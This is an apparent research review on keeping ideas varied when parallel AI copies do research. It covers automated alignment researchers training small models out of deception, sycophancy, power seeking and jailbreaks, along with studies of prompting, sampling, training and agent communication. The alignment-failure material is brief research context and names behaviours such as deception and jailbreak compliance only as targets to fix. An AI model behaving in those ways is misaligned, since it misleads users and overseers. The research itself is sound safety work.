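*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a larger set of experiments. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked together on each of ten alignment failures, looking for ways to train small open models out of them. These failures are unwanted behaviors such as deception, flattery (sycophancy) and obeying disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks). Four other Claude agents first wrote a literature survey for all five copies to read. Each proposed method then had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and the copies shared their results on a forum and leaderboard.

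The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behavior a method closes. It combines several tests with a geometric mean, so a method that fails to improve even one of them scores zero. Across all runs, the copies proposed 1,601 methods.

For each failure, most copies used the same approach. For sycophancy, 98 percent trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, following a 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues. For power seeking, 95 percent used preference training. On jailbreaks and on models that hide their uncertainty, the copies still switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference training once preference training scored better.

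Methods in the same category can differ in ways that affect results. In one sycophancy run, 74 percent of the methods also used activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals directly, and the best method closed 26.4 percent of the gap. When the researchers allowed only plain supervised fine-tuning, the best method closed 4.5 percent, even though the copies proposed more methods. Adding a different training objective raised this to 18.7 percent. A team can therefore make large gains by varying the details within one broad approach.

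Chen and colleagues conclude that how broadly the copies explore does not correlate with their progress. Averaged over the ten failures, the entropy of the copies' work across method families stayed near half its maximum, falling slightly, while the best score kept rising. Each failure had seven to ten method families, so this entropy was equivalent to an even spread over about three.

However, the comparison follows each team over time, and a best-so-far score can only rise or stay level. The score would probably rise for both a broad team and a narrow one, so the comparison cannot show which would have finished higher. In an appendix, the researchers call the first quarter of attempts the exploratory phase and note that teams reached about 80 percent of their final score during it. This timing is weak evidence in either direction, because the first improvements to an untrained model are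 usually the easiest and average entropy was only slightly higher then.

### Starting from human ideas

The August study also tested whether human ideas make better starting points. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety wrote 30 detailed proposals covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues started each of 30 runs from one human idea and compared these runs with 30 others in which the copies chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well.

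Another experiment on jailbreaks is closer to the April comparison. The researchers ran seven teams with no human idea, seven that shared one, and seven with five different ideas, one for each copy. They told each copy with an idea to carry it out faithfully first and then improve on it, but allowed it to switch to another method if that clearly worked better.

Teams with five ideas started with an entropy of 1.9 bits, or 3.7 effective method families, compared with 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families, for teams sharing one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half, all three kinds of team, including those without human ideas, were at about 0.4 bits, or 1.3 effective families out of eight. Their average scores were too close to tell apart, though the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

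Seven teams of each kind are much better evidence than one, but an improvement smaller than one standard deviation between runs could still easily go unnoticed. The difference between two averages of seven runs has a standard error of about 0.53 times that standard deviation.

*MLRC-Bench* (2025) found that extra ideas, whether from people or another AI system, did not consistently help agents running GPT-4o. Those agents may have lacked the skill to carry the ideas out. That explanation fits Claude Opus 4.8 less well, since its best methods outscored the best human idea on all seven failures. However, the human researchers could not run experiments or revise their proposals, while each Claude team could choose its best from roughly 150 scored attempts.

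Human experts may also propose much the same ideas as the copies. For deception, the best human idea and the best Claude method both trained the model to give the same honest answer with and without pressure to lie, and they differed mainly in the details. Adding human ideas like this one would not make a team's ideas much more varied.

### Requiring novelty and removing the forum

For sycophancy and power seeking, Chen and colleagues tried forcing the copies away from familiar methods. Before any training could start, a Claude judge with web search rated how surprising each copy's proposal was, and the copy had to try again unless the rating was above 60 out of 100. The filter did not test whether the copies' proposals differed from one another.

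With the filter, the novelty rating of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The best score improved on sycophancy and stayed about the same on power seeking. When another AI system tested the trained models in realistic conversations, however, the more novel method was much safer on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. With only one filtered run per failure, these differences could be chance, but the runs show that a filter can lead a team to methods it would not otherwise have tried.

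The conversation tests also leave it unclear how much a higher score improves safety. On deception, a middle-ranked method was rated 5.4 for unsafe behavior on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 5.7 for the top-ranked method and 7.5 for the untrained model. If top-ranked methods are no safer than middle-ranked ones, a broader search could raise the score without making the model noticeably safer. This is uncertain because the researchers tested only four methods on each of two failures.

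Another experiment removed the forum and leaderboard, so the five copies could not see each other's results. The best sycophancy score after 150 methods was 17.1 percent, compared with 23.3 percent with sharing. If isolation kept the copies' ideas more varied, the benefit did not make up for the loss of shared findings.

| Set-up | Best score |
|---|---|
| Forum, internet and literature survey | 23.3% |
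| No forum | 17.1% |
| No internet, but a literature survey | 29.4% |
| No internet or literature survey | 20.7% |

Each figure comes from one run, and the researchers saw larger differences than these when they repeated the same set-up. Copies without internet access scored 6.1 points higher than copies with nothing removed, a difference about as large as the drop that removing the forum appeared to cause. Losing internet access probably didn't help that much, so the forum result may also be due to chance.

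*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes agents in ten specialist roles that shared results while working on a model-training task. In 76 of the 86 cases where an experiment built on an earlier one, the earlier experiment came from a different role. This is 88 percent, close to the 90 percent expected if agents chose earlier experiments without regard to role. The agents evidently used each other's work freely, but these figures do not show whether they would have done worse without it.

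### Why the April and August results differ

Different starting directions appeared to help a great deal in April and not at all in August, but the experiments differed in many ways.

| | April 2026 | August 2026, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Copies per team | 9 | 5 |
| Teams of each kind | 1 | 7 |
| Assigned directions | Vague | Detailed human proposals |
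| Shared starting material | Code for earlier methods | Literature survey |
| Extra variety | Lasted | Gone after about 20 methods |

Chance could explain the difference. Even if directions had no effect, a team with directions would finish ahead about half the time. The April gap looks large, at 0.97 against less than 0.69, but without repeated teams nobody knows how much scores normally vary on that task. Repeating the April comparison with seven teams of each kind would cost about $250,000, at $18,000 per team. An August team cost at most about $960 in model use, not counting GPUs, which may be why the researchers could afford more of them.

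The two experiments also tested different things. In April, the assigned directions kept the team's ideas varied, while in August the five human ideas added variety only at the start of the search. The August result is good evidence that adding variety briefly does little on jailbreaks, but it doesn't show whether a team that stayed varied would do better.

Vague directions may keep a team spread out for longer, because a copy can fail several times without leaving its direction. A copy with a detailed proposal has less room to adjust before it turns to whatever approach is at the top of the leaderboard. This is conjecture, but the poor results with specific ideas in the April project support it. But those ideas came from Claude and already overlapped, so they can't be compared cleanly with the human proposals.

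The tasks may differ too. If one method is clearly best, copies lose little by converging on it. Several quite different methods worked on the April problem, with scores from 0.62 to 0.93, so a team that stayed with self-training could have missed a lot. On the August tasks, one approach may have dominated because it was the best, or because the copies followed the most prominent papers. With the novelty filter, the copies found a higher-scoring method for sycophancy, a failure for which 98 percent of proposals had used the same approach. That is some evidence against a single best method, though it comes from only one run.

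The shared literature survey is another possible cause. All five copies read the same descriptions of what had worked before, which could have made their ideas both more alike and better, and left less room for varied directions to improve the results. Nobody has measured how the survey affected variety, so this is also conjecture.

There is even less evidence about the change of model, and no experiment has run both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on the same problem. Opus 4.8's switches to preference training are consistent with it being better at noticing when an approach has stopped working, but Opus 4.6 might have made the same switches on those tasks.

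A useful next test would be to repeat the August jailbreak experiment with vague directions, using the same model, survey and task, but require some teams to stay spread out for the whole run. If those teams still scored no higher, the lack of lasting variety could no longer explain the August result.

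## Sampling and prompting for more varied ideas

A laboratory that wants more varied ideas from a single model can change how it samples the model's answers, change the prompt, or train the model differently. Much of the evidence comes from product ideas, which are easier to collect and compare than research ideas. This evidence applies only partly to research, because a research question limits which ideas make sense, while a new product can start from almost any need.

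### Temperature and related settings

Raising the temperature makes ideas somewhat more varied, but the text becomes incoherent before the gain is large. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, propose products for college students costing under $50. Diversity, measured as the average cosine distance between ideas, rose from 0.618 at temperature 0 to 0.679 at temperature 1, compared with 0.773 for ideas that business students wrote in 2021. Above 1, the output was often nonsensical. Deng and colleagues also found that the model's ideas for fitness products remained less varied than people's at a higher temperature.

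This is probably because temperature affects every token, while only a few tokens determine which idea a proposal describes. Suppose a high temperature gives each token a 1 percent chance of being out of place. A 200-token proposal then has an 87 percent chance of containing at least one out-of-place token, even if its idea is the usual one.

Other settings limit this damage by removing unlikely tokens before the draw. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total. Min-p sampling drops every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the top token's. In the earlier example with four tokens, the top token had a 45 percent chance at temperature 2, so a fraction of one fifth would put the cut-off at 9 percent and remove the fourth token, which had 8 percent. These settings make a high temperature safer, but they can't add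 an idea that the model would almost never start to write.

Changing the temperature has done little to make research proposals more original or varied either. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues let agents choose a temperature between 0 and 1 for each step. A model judge compared each proposal with a reference proposal on the same problem and picked the more original one. GPT-4.1 won 9.9 percent of these comparisons when it could vary the temperature and 12.2 percent with a plain request. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 research proposals in each of six conditions, using two kinds of agent group at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. One kind of group produced more varied proposals than the other at every temperature, so extra randomness did not cancel out the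 effect of how the agents worked together.

### Long lists and separate sessions

The number of ideas a model writes in one session affects their diversity much more than the temperature does. When GPT-4o wrote 100 product ideas per session, their diversity was 0.679. When each idea came from a fresh session, diversity fell to 0.452, the lowest score of any procedure in the study.

Each parallel copy starts in a fresh session. If a laboratory gives ten copies the same question and each proposes one hypothesis, no copy can see what the others have proposed and avoid repeating it. This is the most obvious way to run parallel research, and it produced the most overlap in this study.

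The long lists probably did better because they took each session past the model's most common ideas. Meincke and colleagues had noticed in 2024 that these ideas often appeared early in an answer. The model's ability to see its earlier ideas does not fully explain the result. Terwiesch and colleagues drew their 100 ideas at random from 20 sessions of 100 ideas each, so about 95 percent of the pairs they compared came from different sessions, and the model could not see one session's ideas while working in another. Even at temperature 0, where chance plays almost no part, long lists were more varied than single ideas from fresh sessions.

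The uneven list from earlier, with ten favorites and 190 rarer ideas, shows how large this effect could be. If each copy submits the first idea it draws, two copies match about once in 16 tries. If each copy instead lists 20 different ideas and submits one at random, they match about once in 40 tries. With lists of 100, they match about once in 190 tries, close to the rate of once in 200 if all the ideas were equally likely.

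The copies don't need to communicate for this, but each has to choose its idea at random. If every copy submits the idea it rates highest, much of the overlap returns. However, a random choice makes no use of any ability the model has to pick out better ideas, and Terwiesch and colleagues did not test whether ideas late in a list are worse.

Alternatively, one session can write the whole list, and the laboratory can give each copy a different item. This prevents exact repeats, but the items should probably be broad directions, because Claude copies did much worse when they had to carry out specific ideas from a list written in advance.

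The ideas in a list can also stay on one theme without repeating each other, which Deng and colleagues call fixation. For example, if an early fitness idea is a smart device that tracks progress, later ideas tend to be other devices that combine sensors and feedback.

Longer lists do keep adding different ideas, but slowly. For each of 200 student ideas, Terwiesch and colleagues found the closest idea that GPT-4o had produced. The average distance between them fell from 0.546 with 100 model ideas to 0.478 with 1,000. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711.

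### Personas, constraints and step-by-step prompts

In 2024, Meincke and colleagues made the first large comparison of prompts, testing 35 on GPT-4. Most made little difference. The plain prompt gave ideas with an average similarity of 0.377, where lower means more varied. Telling the model it was Steve Jobs gave 0.368, offering it a tip 0.374, and threatening to turn it off 0.375. Including a *Harvard Business Review* article on brainstorming in the prompt made the ideas slightly more alike, at 0.387. The step-by-step prompt described earlier, which starts with short titles, gave 0.255, close to the 0.243 for the students' ideas.

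However, the step-by-step result came from a newer version of GPT-4 than the plain-prompt result. In the 2026 study, ideas from a later release of that newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, had a similarity of 0.244 with no special prompt. Much of the apparent gain in 2024 may therefore have come from the change of model. Meincke and colleagues also compared the two prompts on the same model in runs of about 1,200 ideas. The step-by-step prompt produced more varied ideas, mainly between the 100th and the 500th, but the advantage disappeared after about 750 ideas.

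The 2026 study compared its prompts only on GPT-4o. For the personas, the researchers told each of 20 sessions to write as a different student, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. For the constraints, they required every product in a session to meet one requirement, such as folding flat to fit in an envelope. The last column shows the share of the gap between the plain prompt and the students that each method closed.

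| Method | Diversity | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Students without AI | 0.773 | |
| Random personas | 0.757 | 83% |
| Student chooses the problem, model solves it | 0.739 | 64% |
| Random constraints | 0.735 | 60% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 0.698 | 20% |
| Random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt | 0.686 | 7% |
| Plain prompt | 0.679 | 0% |
| Make each idea bolder, twice | 0.575 | gap wider |
| One idea per fresh session | 0.452 | gap wider |

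The sonnets show that random text does little unless it relates to the task. Asking for bolder ideas backfired because the model made products bolder in only a few ways, and many of the revised products featured scents. A laboratory that tells every copy to be more original could have the same problem.

Personas of ordinary students with diverse backgrounds gave more varied ideas than strange personas such as a time traveler or a sentient cloud. Constraints worked best when they were extreme but physically possible, such as fitting inside a walnut shell, rather than impossible, such as running on happiness.

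Deng and colleagues also argue for ordinary personas. In their account, giving each session a different persona starts it in a different part of the model's combined knowledge. Famous innovators make poor starting points because texts often mention them together. But a persona stays in the prompt for the whole session, so it also makes that session's ideas more alike. In the earlier entropy formula, this means personas increase the differences between sessions but reduce the variety within each one. Deng and colleagues therefore combined ordinary personas with the step-by-step prompt, and found that this made the model's ideas more varied than people's.

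That seems to contradict the table, where the students' ideas are more varied than those from any prompt. But Terwiesch and colleagues did not test personas and the step-by-step prompt together, and they measured variety with embeddings, which tend to exaggerate how varied people's ideas are. Deng and colleagues sorted ideas by meaning and gave people and models matching instructions. Random personas came within 0.016 of the students, so a small bias in the measure could reverse the order.

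Wording is probably not the main reason for the gap between the students and the plainly prompted GPT-4, though. Terwiesch and colleagues had a model rewrite all the students' and GPT-4's ideas in the same neutral style, and 80 percent of the gap remained. They did not repeat this check for the personas or constraints, so vocabulary could account for part of those gains.

Personas don't always make ideas more varied, either. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) also reports a benefit from mixing personas, but Terwiesch and colleagues found the opposite when they reanalyzed a set of business ideas from 2024. Boussioux and colleagues had collected the ideas by asking GPT-4 for problems and solutions related to reusing materials. Ideas written with random personas were more alike than ideas written without them in all four comparisons, by 0.06 to 0.10.

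The effect on quality is mostly unknown, because neither study of student products rated the ideas that came from the more varied prompts. Terwiesch and colleagues asked potential customers about the 200 student ideas and 200 ideas from GPT-4. The further a student idea was from the closest model idea, the less people wanted to buy the product. Each group had 48 ideas that scored above the median for both novelty and appeal, but the students had 69 that were novel and unappealing, compared with 34 for the model. Much of the students' extra variety therefore came from products that few people wanted. A prompt that makes a model's ideas as varied as the students' could also lead it to produce more unappealing ones.

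Personas may carry over to research less well than constraints do. A night-shift nurse has needs that other students lack, but her job doesn't give her ideas about learning-rate schedules. A useful research persona would need different technical knowledge, such as that of a computer memory specialist. A constraint can directly rule out the common answers. In the invented laboratory, telling some copies not to change the schedule or the optimizer would force them to look elsewhere. It would also stop them from finding a better schedule, so the laboratory should leave a few copies unconstrained.

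### Verbalized Sampling

Verbalized Sampling has the model write several answers with a probability for each, after which the program draws one of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example prompt "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." A laboratory could use a prompt like this one:

> Propose five ways to make a small language model train faster. Give each the probability that you would propose it.

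Suppose a model proposes cosine decay 90 percent of the time when asked for a single idea. Two copies then both propose it 81 percent of the time. With Verbalized Sampling, both copies might write the same five ideas with probabilities of 35, 25, 20, 12 and 8 percent. If each copy drew one idea according to those probabilities, they would pick the same idea only about 25 percent of the time. This works even if the probabilities are inaccurate, as long as they are less lopsided than the model's usual behavior.

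Zhang and colleagues proposed Verbalized Sampling to counter typicality bias and reported that it recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports less favorable results from an independent test, which compared Verbalized Sampling with simply asking for many answers at once. The table shows percentage coverage on a set of simple questions after up to 100 answers. A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the user's message.

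| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List, in the user's message | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| List with probabilities, in the user's message | 93.8 | 87.2 |
| List, in the system prompt | 83.0 | 76.3 |
| List with probabilities, in the system prompt (original method) | 89.3 | 77.6 |

Adding probabilities helped in three of the four comparisons, but the plain list in the user's message did better than the original method for both models. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from asking for a list, which fits the results on product ideas. The probabilities may still help decide which answer to draw, a step that a coverage test like this one does not measure.

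The test used simple questions whose answers can be listed and checked, so it is weak evidence about whether either method finds better research ideas. When asked for five research ideas, a model could list five versions of one schedule. Asking for five different kinds of method and then drawing one at random would be safer.

### Training for creativity

Prompts have to work against whatever the model learned in training. Kargupta and colleagues tried changing the training instead. They trained an agent called AI Night-Scientist to write long-term research proposals, using Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion weights. The agent receives only the title of a research grant and takes up to five steps. It can search the literature, simulate a debate between experts, challenge an assumption, write a draft or stop.

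The first three actions have five levels of creativity, each with its own description. At the lowest level, the agent challenges a narrow assumption of its current proposal. At the highest, it challenges an assumption that a whole field shares. Early in training, the program sometimes swaps the agent's chosen action for another, so that the agent tries actions it would normally avoid.

The training uses reinforcement learning on the titles of 4,414 US National Science Foundation grants. GPT-4.1 splits each finished proposal into separate ideas and scores it on distance from earlier work, feasibility and relevance. The reward is the average of the three scores. The feasibility score depends only on the weakest part of the plan, which discourages proposals with one impossible step.

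The researchers tested the agent on 491 other grants. The original applications are not public, so GPT-5.1 reconstructed a plausible proposal for each grant from its abstract, reported outcomes and related papers. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the agent's proposal or the reconstruction was more original, and a separate model predicted which would receive more citations. The last two columns give the effective number of research paradigms and of contribution types, each out of seven.

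| Model | Wins on originality | Wins on citations | Paradigms | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, plain request | 2.5% | 0.5% | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4.1, plain request | 12.2% | 3.9% | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to vary temperature | 19.8% | 11.5% | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Night-Scientist, 8 billion weights | 56.3% | 29.9% | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| Night-Scientist, also rewarded for each step | 61.6% | 26.2% | 6.0 | 2.5 |

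The agent trained with described levels of creativity did far better than the one trained with temperature levels, although both had the same reward for the final proposal. This is good evidence that telling a model how to depart from the usual answer works better than adding randomness. The evidence also comes from research proposals, and the diversity figures are based on categories rather than wording. However, GPT-4.1 had slightly more variety in contribution types without special training.

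In the last row, rewarding each step for exploring new directions and contributing to the proposal made individual proposals more original, but the set as a whole covered fewer kinds of research.

The originality scores are less certain than their size suggests. Two people checked a sample of the comparisons and agreed with each other 86.7 percent of the time, while GPT-5.1, the judge, agreed with people 72.4 percent of the time. If the judge's mistakes were random, even a very weak model should have won more than a quarter of its comparisons, but the untrained Qwen3-8B won 2.5 percent. The disagreements may be concentrated in close cases, or the judge may favor something people don't, such as bold language. Training on one model's judgments of novelty and testing with a related model could reward the same preference twice. In one example, the agent rewarded for each step proposed virtual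 teachers that make deliberate mistakes for students to find. The researchers considered this the most novel proposal they compared, but it also reported precise learning gains that nobody could verify.

The larger problem for parallel research is that the study measures variety across different grants. A model could use a different paradigm for each of 491 problems and still give every copy the same idea for any one of them. To check for this, the researchers would have to run many copies on the same title before and after training.

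Two other training methods target differences between repeated answers more directly. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model so that a laboratory can steer its samples toward different correct solutions. In mathematics and programming, it preserves diversity during later reinforcement learning. *Forty Shades of Blue* describes training with mode tokens, markers that specify which kind of answer the model should produce. A laboratory could give each parallel copy a different marker. However, success on problems with known answers does not guarantee useful variety in research.

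### Choosing a varied set

A laboratory that can choose among many proposals does not need a specially trained model to get varied ideas. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe DivAlign, a procedure that suggests one research direction to each scientist in a group. They tested it with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 95 AI researchers.

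First, the model summarizes each researcher's past work, tools and unsolved problems. It then writes five directions for that person and rates how well each one fits. The fit score is the average of three ratings, for whether the researcher could carry out the direction, whether they know the relevant literature well enough, and whether they would learn something new. Finally, a program fills the set one direction at a time. At each step it picks the remaining researcher and direction with the highest value of

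$$A(r,d) - \lambda \max_{d' \in S} \operatorname{sim}(d,d')$$

Here $A(r,d)$ is the fit between researcher *r* and direction *d*, *S* is the set of directions already chosen, sim is cosine similarity, and λ sets the penalty for overlap. With λ = 0.2, a direction with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.9 to one already chosen gets a value of 0.62. A direction with a fit of 0.75 and a similarity of 0.4 gets 0.67, so the program ranks it higher.

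| Procedure | Similarity to the nearest other direction | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Short profile, one direction | 0.704 | 0.752 |
| Detailed profile, one direction | 0.706 | 0.772 |
| Detailed profile, best-fitting of five | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| Detailed profile, five directions, overlap penalty | 0.608 | 0.773 |

More detailed profiles improved the fit but did not reduce overlap. This suggests that elaborate research personas would not be enough to stop copies from proposing overlapping ideas. The overlap penalty reduced similarity while barely reducing fit, because most researchers had several directions that suited them about equally well.

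Part of this gain follows from the design, since Xu and colleagues measured similarity with the same embeddings that the program used to choose directions. The program could have chosen directions that differed only in wording. A blind comparison by sixteen AI researchers provides some evidence against this. In 64 trials, they more often preferred DivAlign's sets of five directions to those from the short profiles for breadth, lack of overlap and quality. But they did not compare DivAlign's sets with the best-fitting directions chosen without a penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed. The fit scores also come from a model, and nobody carried out the proposed research.

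The procedure would be easy to adapt to parallel copies. Each copy could write five proposals, and a program could choose one per copy before any experiments begin. The copies would not have to communicate, but the program would have to see all their proposals. The overlap penalty might matter more with stronger models. When Xu and colleagues had the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the directions, the best-fitting ones were more alike than Haiku's, with a nearest similarity of 0.689 compared with 0.663. The penalty lowered these figures to 0.620 for Sonnet and 0.608 for Haiku.

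## Communication between parallel agents

A program such as DivAlign can give each copy a different direction before work begins, but it has no influence once results arrive. From then on, overlap depends on how much the copies see of each other's work. Isolated copies repeat one another because they have no record of what the others have tried. Sharing results lets them avoid exact repeats, but it also tends to make them converge on the first good result.

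### A shared leaderboard

Suppose four copies try to speed up the training of a small model, and each runs one experiment per round for four rounds. A better learning-rate schedule speeds up training right away, but further work on it adds nothing. A new optimizer looks useless until someone has tuned it. The table shows the speed-up one copy reaches after a given number of rounds on a direction.

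| Rounds of work | Schedule | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 3 | 4% | 6% |
| 4 | 4% | 8% |

Three copies begin with the schedule and one with the optimizer. If they work in isolation, the three schedule copies run nearly the same experiments, so two of them add almost nothing, but the fourth keeps tuning the optimizer and reaches 8 percent. If they share a leaderboard from the start, the fourth copy sees after one round that it is behind, at 0 percent against 3, and switches to the schedule. The team can then divide the schedule variants without repeating any, but it finishes at only 4 percent. If the leaderboard opens only after the third round, it shows the optimizer ahead, and all four copies can spend the last round on different refinements of the optimizer.

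Isolation helped only because one copy happened to start with the optimizer. If each copy has a 20 percent chance of starting there, there is a 41 percent chance that none of the four will, in which case the timing of the leaderboard makes no difference. If the optimizer had never improved, the copy working on it would have wasted all four rounds, and immediate sharing would have been better.

### Transient diversity

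Philosophers of science use the term transient diversity for a variety of approaches that lasts long enough for a community to test them properly and then gives way to agreement. Zollman argued for its value in 2010, using models of researchers who learn from each other's results. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, draw on this work and illustrate it with research on peptic ulcers. Early evidence supported stomach acid as the cause, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. Research on a bacterial cause nearly stopped, but a few groups continued, and in 1984 Marshall and Warren published evidence that an infection was responsible. The case fits the theory, but we can't test whether slower communication would have produced the answer sooner.

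Simulations allow that kind of rerun. Many use an NK landscape, in which a solution is a list of *N* yes-or-no choices and the value of each choice depends on *K* others:

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(x_i;\, x_{i_1}, \dots, x_{i_K})$$

Here $x_i$ is choice *i*, $x_{i_1}$ to $x_{i_K}$ are the choices it depends on, and the computer draws the values of each $f_i$ at random. If *K* were 0, a searcher could improve one choice at a time and always reach the best solution. With larger *K*, searchers get stuck. For example, suppose the old optimizer with a low learning rate scores 60. Changing only the optimizer gives 50, changing only the rate gives 40, and changing both gives 90. A searcher who changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at 60.

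Lazer and Friedman used this model in 2007 to study how often researchers should copy their most successful neighbor. Frequent copying raised scores sooner but led to worse results in the long run, because the whole community settled on a solution like the 60 above before anyone found the 90.

In *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, O’Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues add an AI system that all 100 simulated researchers can consult. The researchers face 20 choices, each depending on five others, and there are about a million possible solutions. In each round, a researcher has a 25 percent chance of learning from others and otherwise changes one choice at random to see whether it helps.

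In one version, the AI replaces part of the learning from neighbors. A shared AI picks one of the ten best researchers and passes on four of that researcher's 20 choices. A personalized AI instead tries all 16 combinations of those four choices and recommends the one that best fits the rest of the user's solution. Researchers accept a suggestion only if it improves their score.

When researchers consulted the shared AI in a quarter of their learning steps, their solutions improved quickly but leveled off at a lower quality. These solutions also became alike faster than those of researchers without AI, a pattern that O'Brien and colleagues call an epistemic monoculture. The personalized AI produced the best results at this rate of use. When researchers consulted it in three quarters of their learning steps, however, they too settled on a poorer solution, and a community in which only half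 the members had access did best.

In the other version, the AI replaces the researchers' own exploration, and the shared AI always does worst, partly because researchers lose time for exploring. At the higher rate, they explore for themselves in only 19 percent of rounds, compared with 75 percent without AI, and the AI's suggestions rarely help late in the simulation. The version in which the AI replaces learning from neighbors is better evidence that similarity itself does harm, because researchers still explore in 75 percent of rounds.

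These results depend on the problem and the deadline. On an easy problem, fast sharing gets everyone to the best solution sooner, and a team that must stop early may also prefer fast sharing for its quick gains. When O'Brien and colleagues made each choice depend on ten others, the effect of AI use reversed, and consulting the personalized AI more often was helpful.

The simulated researchers also begin at random places, so any two disagree on about half of their choices, but copies of one model begin much closer together. Slower communication can only preserve the variety a team already has, so delayed sharing probably works best together with assigned directions. The simulated researchers copy whatever scores higher, whereas real agents, like the copies in Anthropic's April experiment, can look into why a result was poor.

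### Discussion groups that write proposals

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports the most detailed experiment on communication and idea diversity, which looks at discussion within small teams. Chen and colleagues had groups of agents write research proposals on 20 machine-learning topics, such as robotics and causal reasoning. In most set-ups, three agents running DeepSeek-V3 discussed the topic for four rounds, with access to a literature search, and one of them then wrote the proposal. Fifty groups of each kind worked on each topic, producing 1,000 proposals per kind.

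The groups never saw each other's work, so the experiment measures how discussion within a group changes the overlap between groups. This matters to a laboratory that runs many small groups, but the experiment does not test a forum that connects all of them.

The main measure was the Vendi score, the effective number that treats similar texts as partly the same. For *n* proposals, the researchers put the cosine similarity of every pair into a table, divide the table by *n* and compute its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1. The score is

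$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

The Vendi score counts two proposals with a similarity of 0.8 as 1.4 ideas, because their normalized similarity matrix has eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1. Five doctoral students compared sets of proposals without knowing their source, and in 87 percent of comparisons the score matched the majority's judgment of which set was more diverse.

The table shows the score for all 1,000 proposals together and the average score within a topic. DeepSeek-V3 rated 60 proposals per group from 1 to 10 on quality and workability.

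| Group | All topics | Within a topic | Quality | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year doctoral students | 8.1 | 2.8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Leader and two collaborators | 6.9 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Mixed seniority | 6.1 | 2.5 | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Senior peers without roles | 5.6 | 1.7 or 3.1 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.6 | 2.2 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that authority narrows the range of a group's ideas and that groups of juniors produce the most varied ones. The juniors' proposals were also the most workable, although the judge rated them the least novel individually.

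The ranking is uncertain because the low score for experts from different fields may reflect one unsuitable set of roles instead of a general problem with mixing disciplines. The experts were an AI researcher, a biologist and a medical researcher, apparently for all 20 topics. Those roles would steer proposals on every topic toward biomedicine, and the proposals' titles did often use words such as "multi-scale", "biological" and "clinical".

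The figures for senior peers also conflict. One comparison puts their variety score within a topic at 3.1, and another implies 1.7. Adding a leader makes proposals less varied if the higher figure is right, but more varied if the lower one is. New runs at two other temperatures support the higher figure. Groups with a leader scored 18 percent below senior peers at a temperature of 0.3 and 19 percent below them at 1.0, so a leader probably reduces variety by about a fifth.

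The advantage of junior personas disappeared in closer tests. When Chen and colleagues kept the discussion format the same and varied only the personas and the tone of the instructions, senior personas averaged 3.02 and junior ones 2.89. In another comparison, senior personas scored 3.13 and junior ones 2.24. Directive and open instructions did not produce significantly different results.

Transcripts suggest that a leader narrows the discussion because collaborators stay close to the leader's opening. In one session on neuroscience, the leader asked one collaborator to cover applications of brain imaging and the other to cover its limitations and ethics. Both did, and the final proposal combined brain imaging with memory and decision-making disorders. Collaborators opened with agreement in about 61 percent of leader-led sessions and with disagreement in fewer than 1 percent. They still added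 material, since each contribution differed from the earlier discussion about as much as a student's did (0.295 against 0.306). But their contributions were more similar to the leader's opening than students' contributions were to their first speaker's (0.63 against 0.44). In a student group on causal reasoning, the first speaker asked how researchers check their assumptions when they don't know the true causal structure, a problem that could lead to a different project.

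Larger groups produced only slightly more varied proposals. As the number of agents per group rose from three to seven, the average variety score within a topic rose 7 percent, from 3.09 to 3.32, with increases on 17 of the 20 topics. Chen and colleagues divide the score by the number of agents and report that this measure of efficiency fell from 1.03 to 0.47. That ratio is hard to interpret because every group wrote one proposal whatever its size, and the score covers 50 proposals from 50 groups. A laboratory could have used the extra agents to run more groups instead.

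### Private first drafts and subgroups

Chen and colleagues also tested two ways of keeping agents independent for longer. In the nominal group technique, a method from human brainstorming, each agent writes privately before the discussion starts. In the subgroup format, a program randomly divides the agents into new small groups each round, and agents see only what their own groups have written. A leader then reads the last few rounds and writes the proposal.

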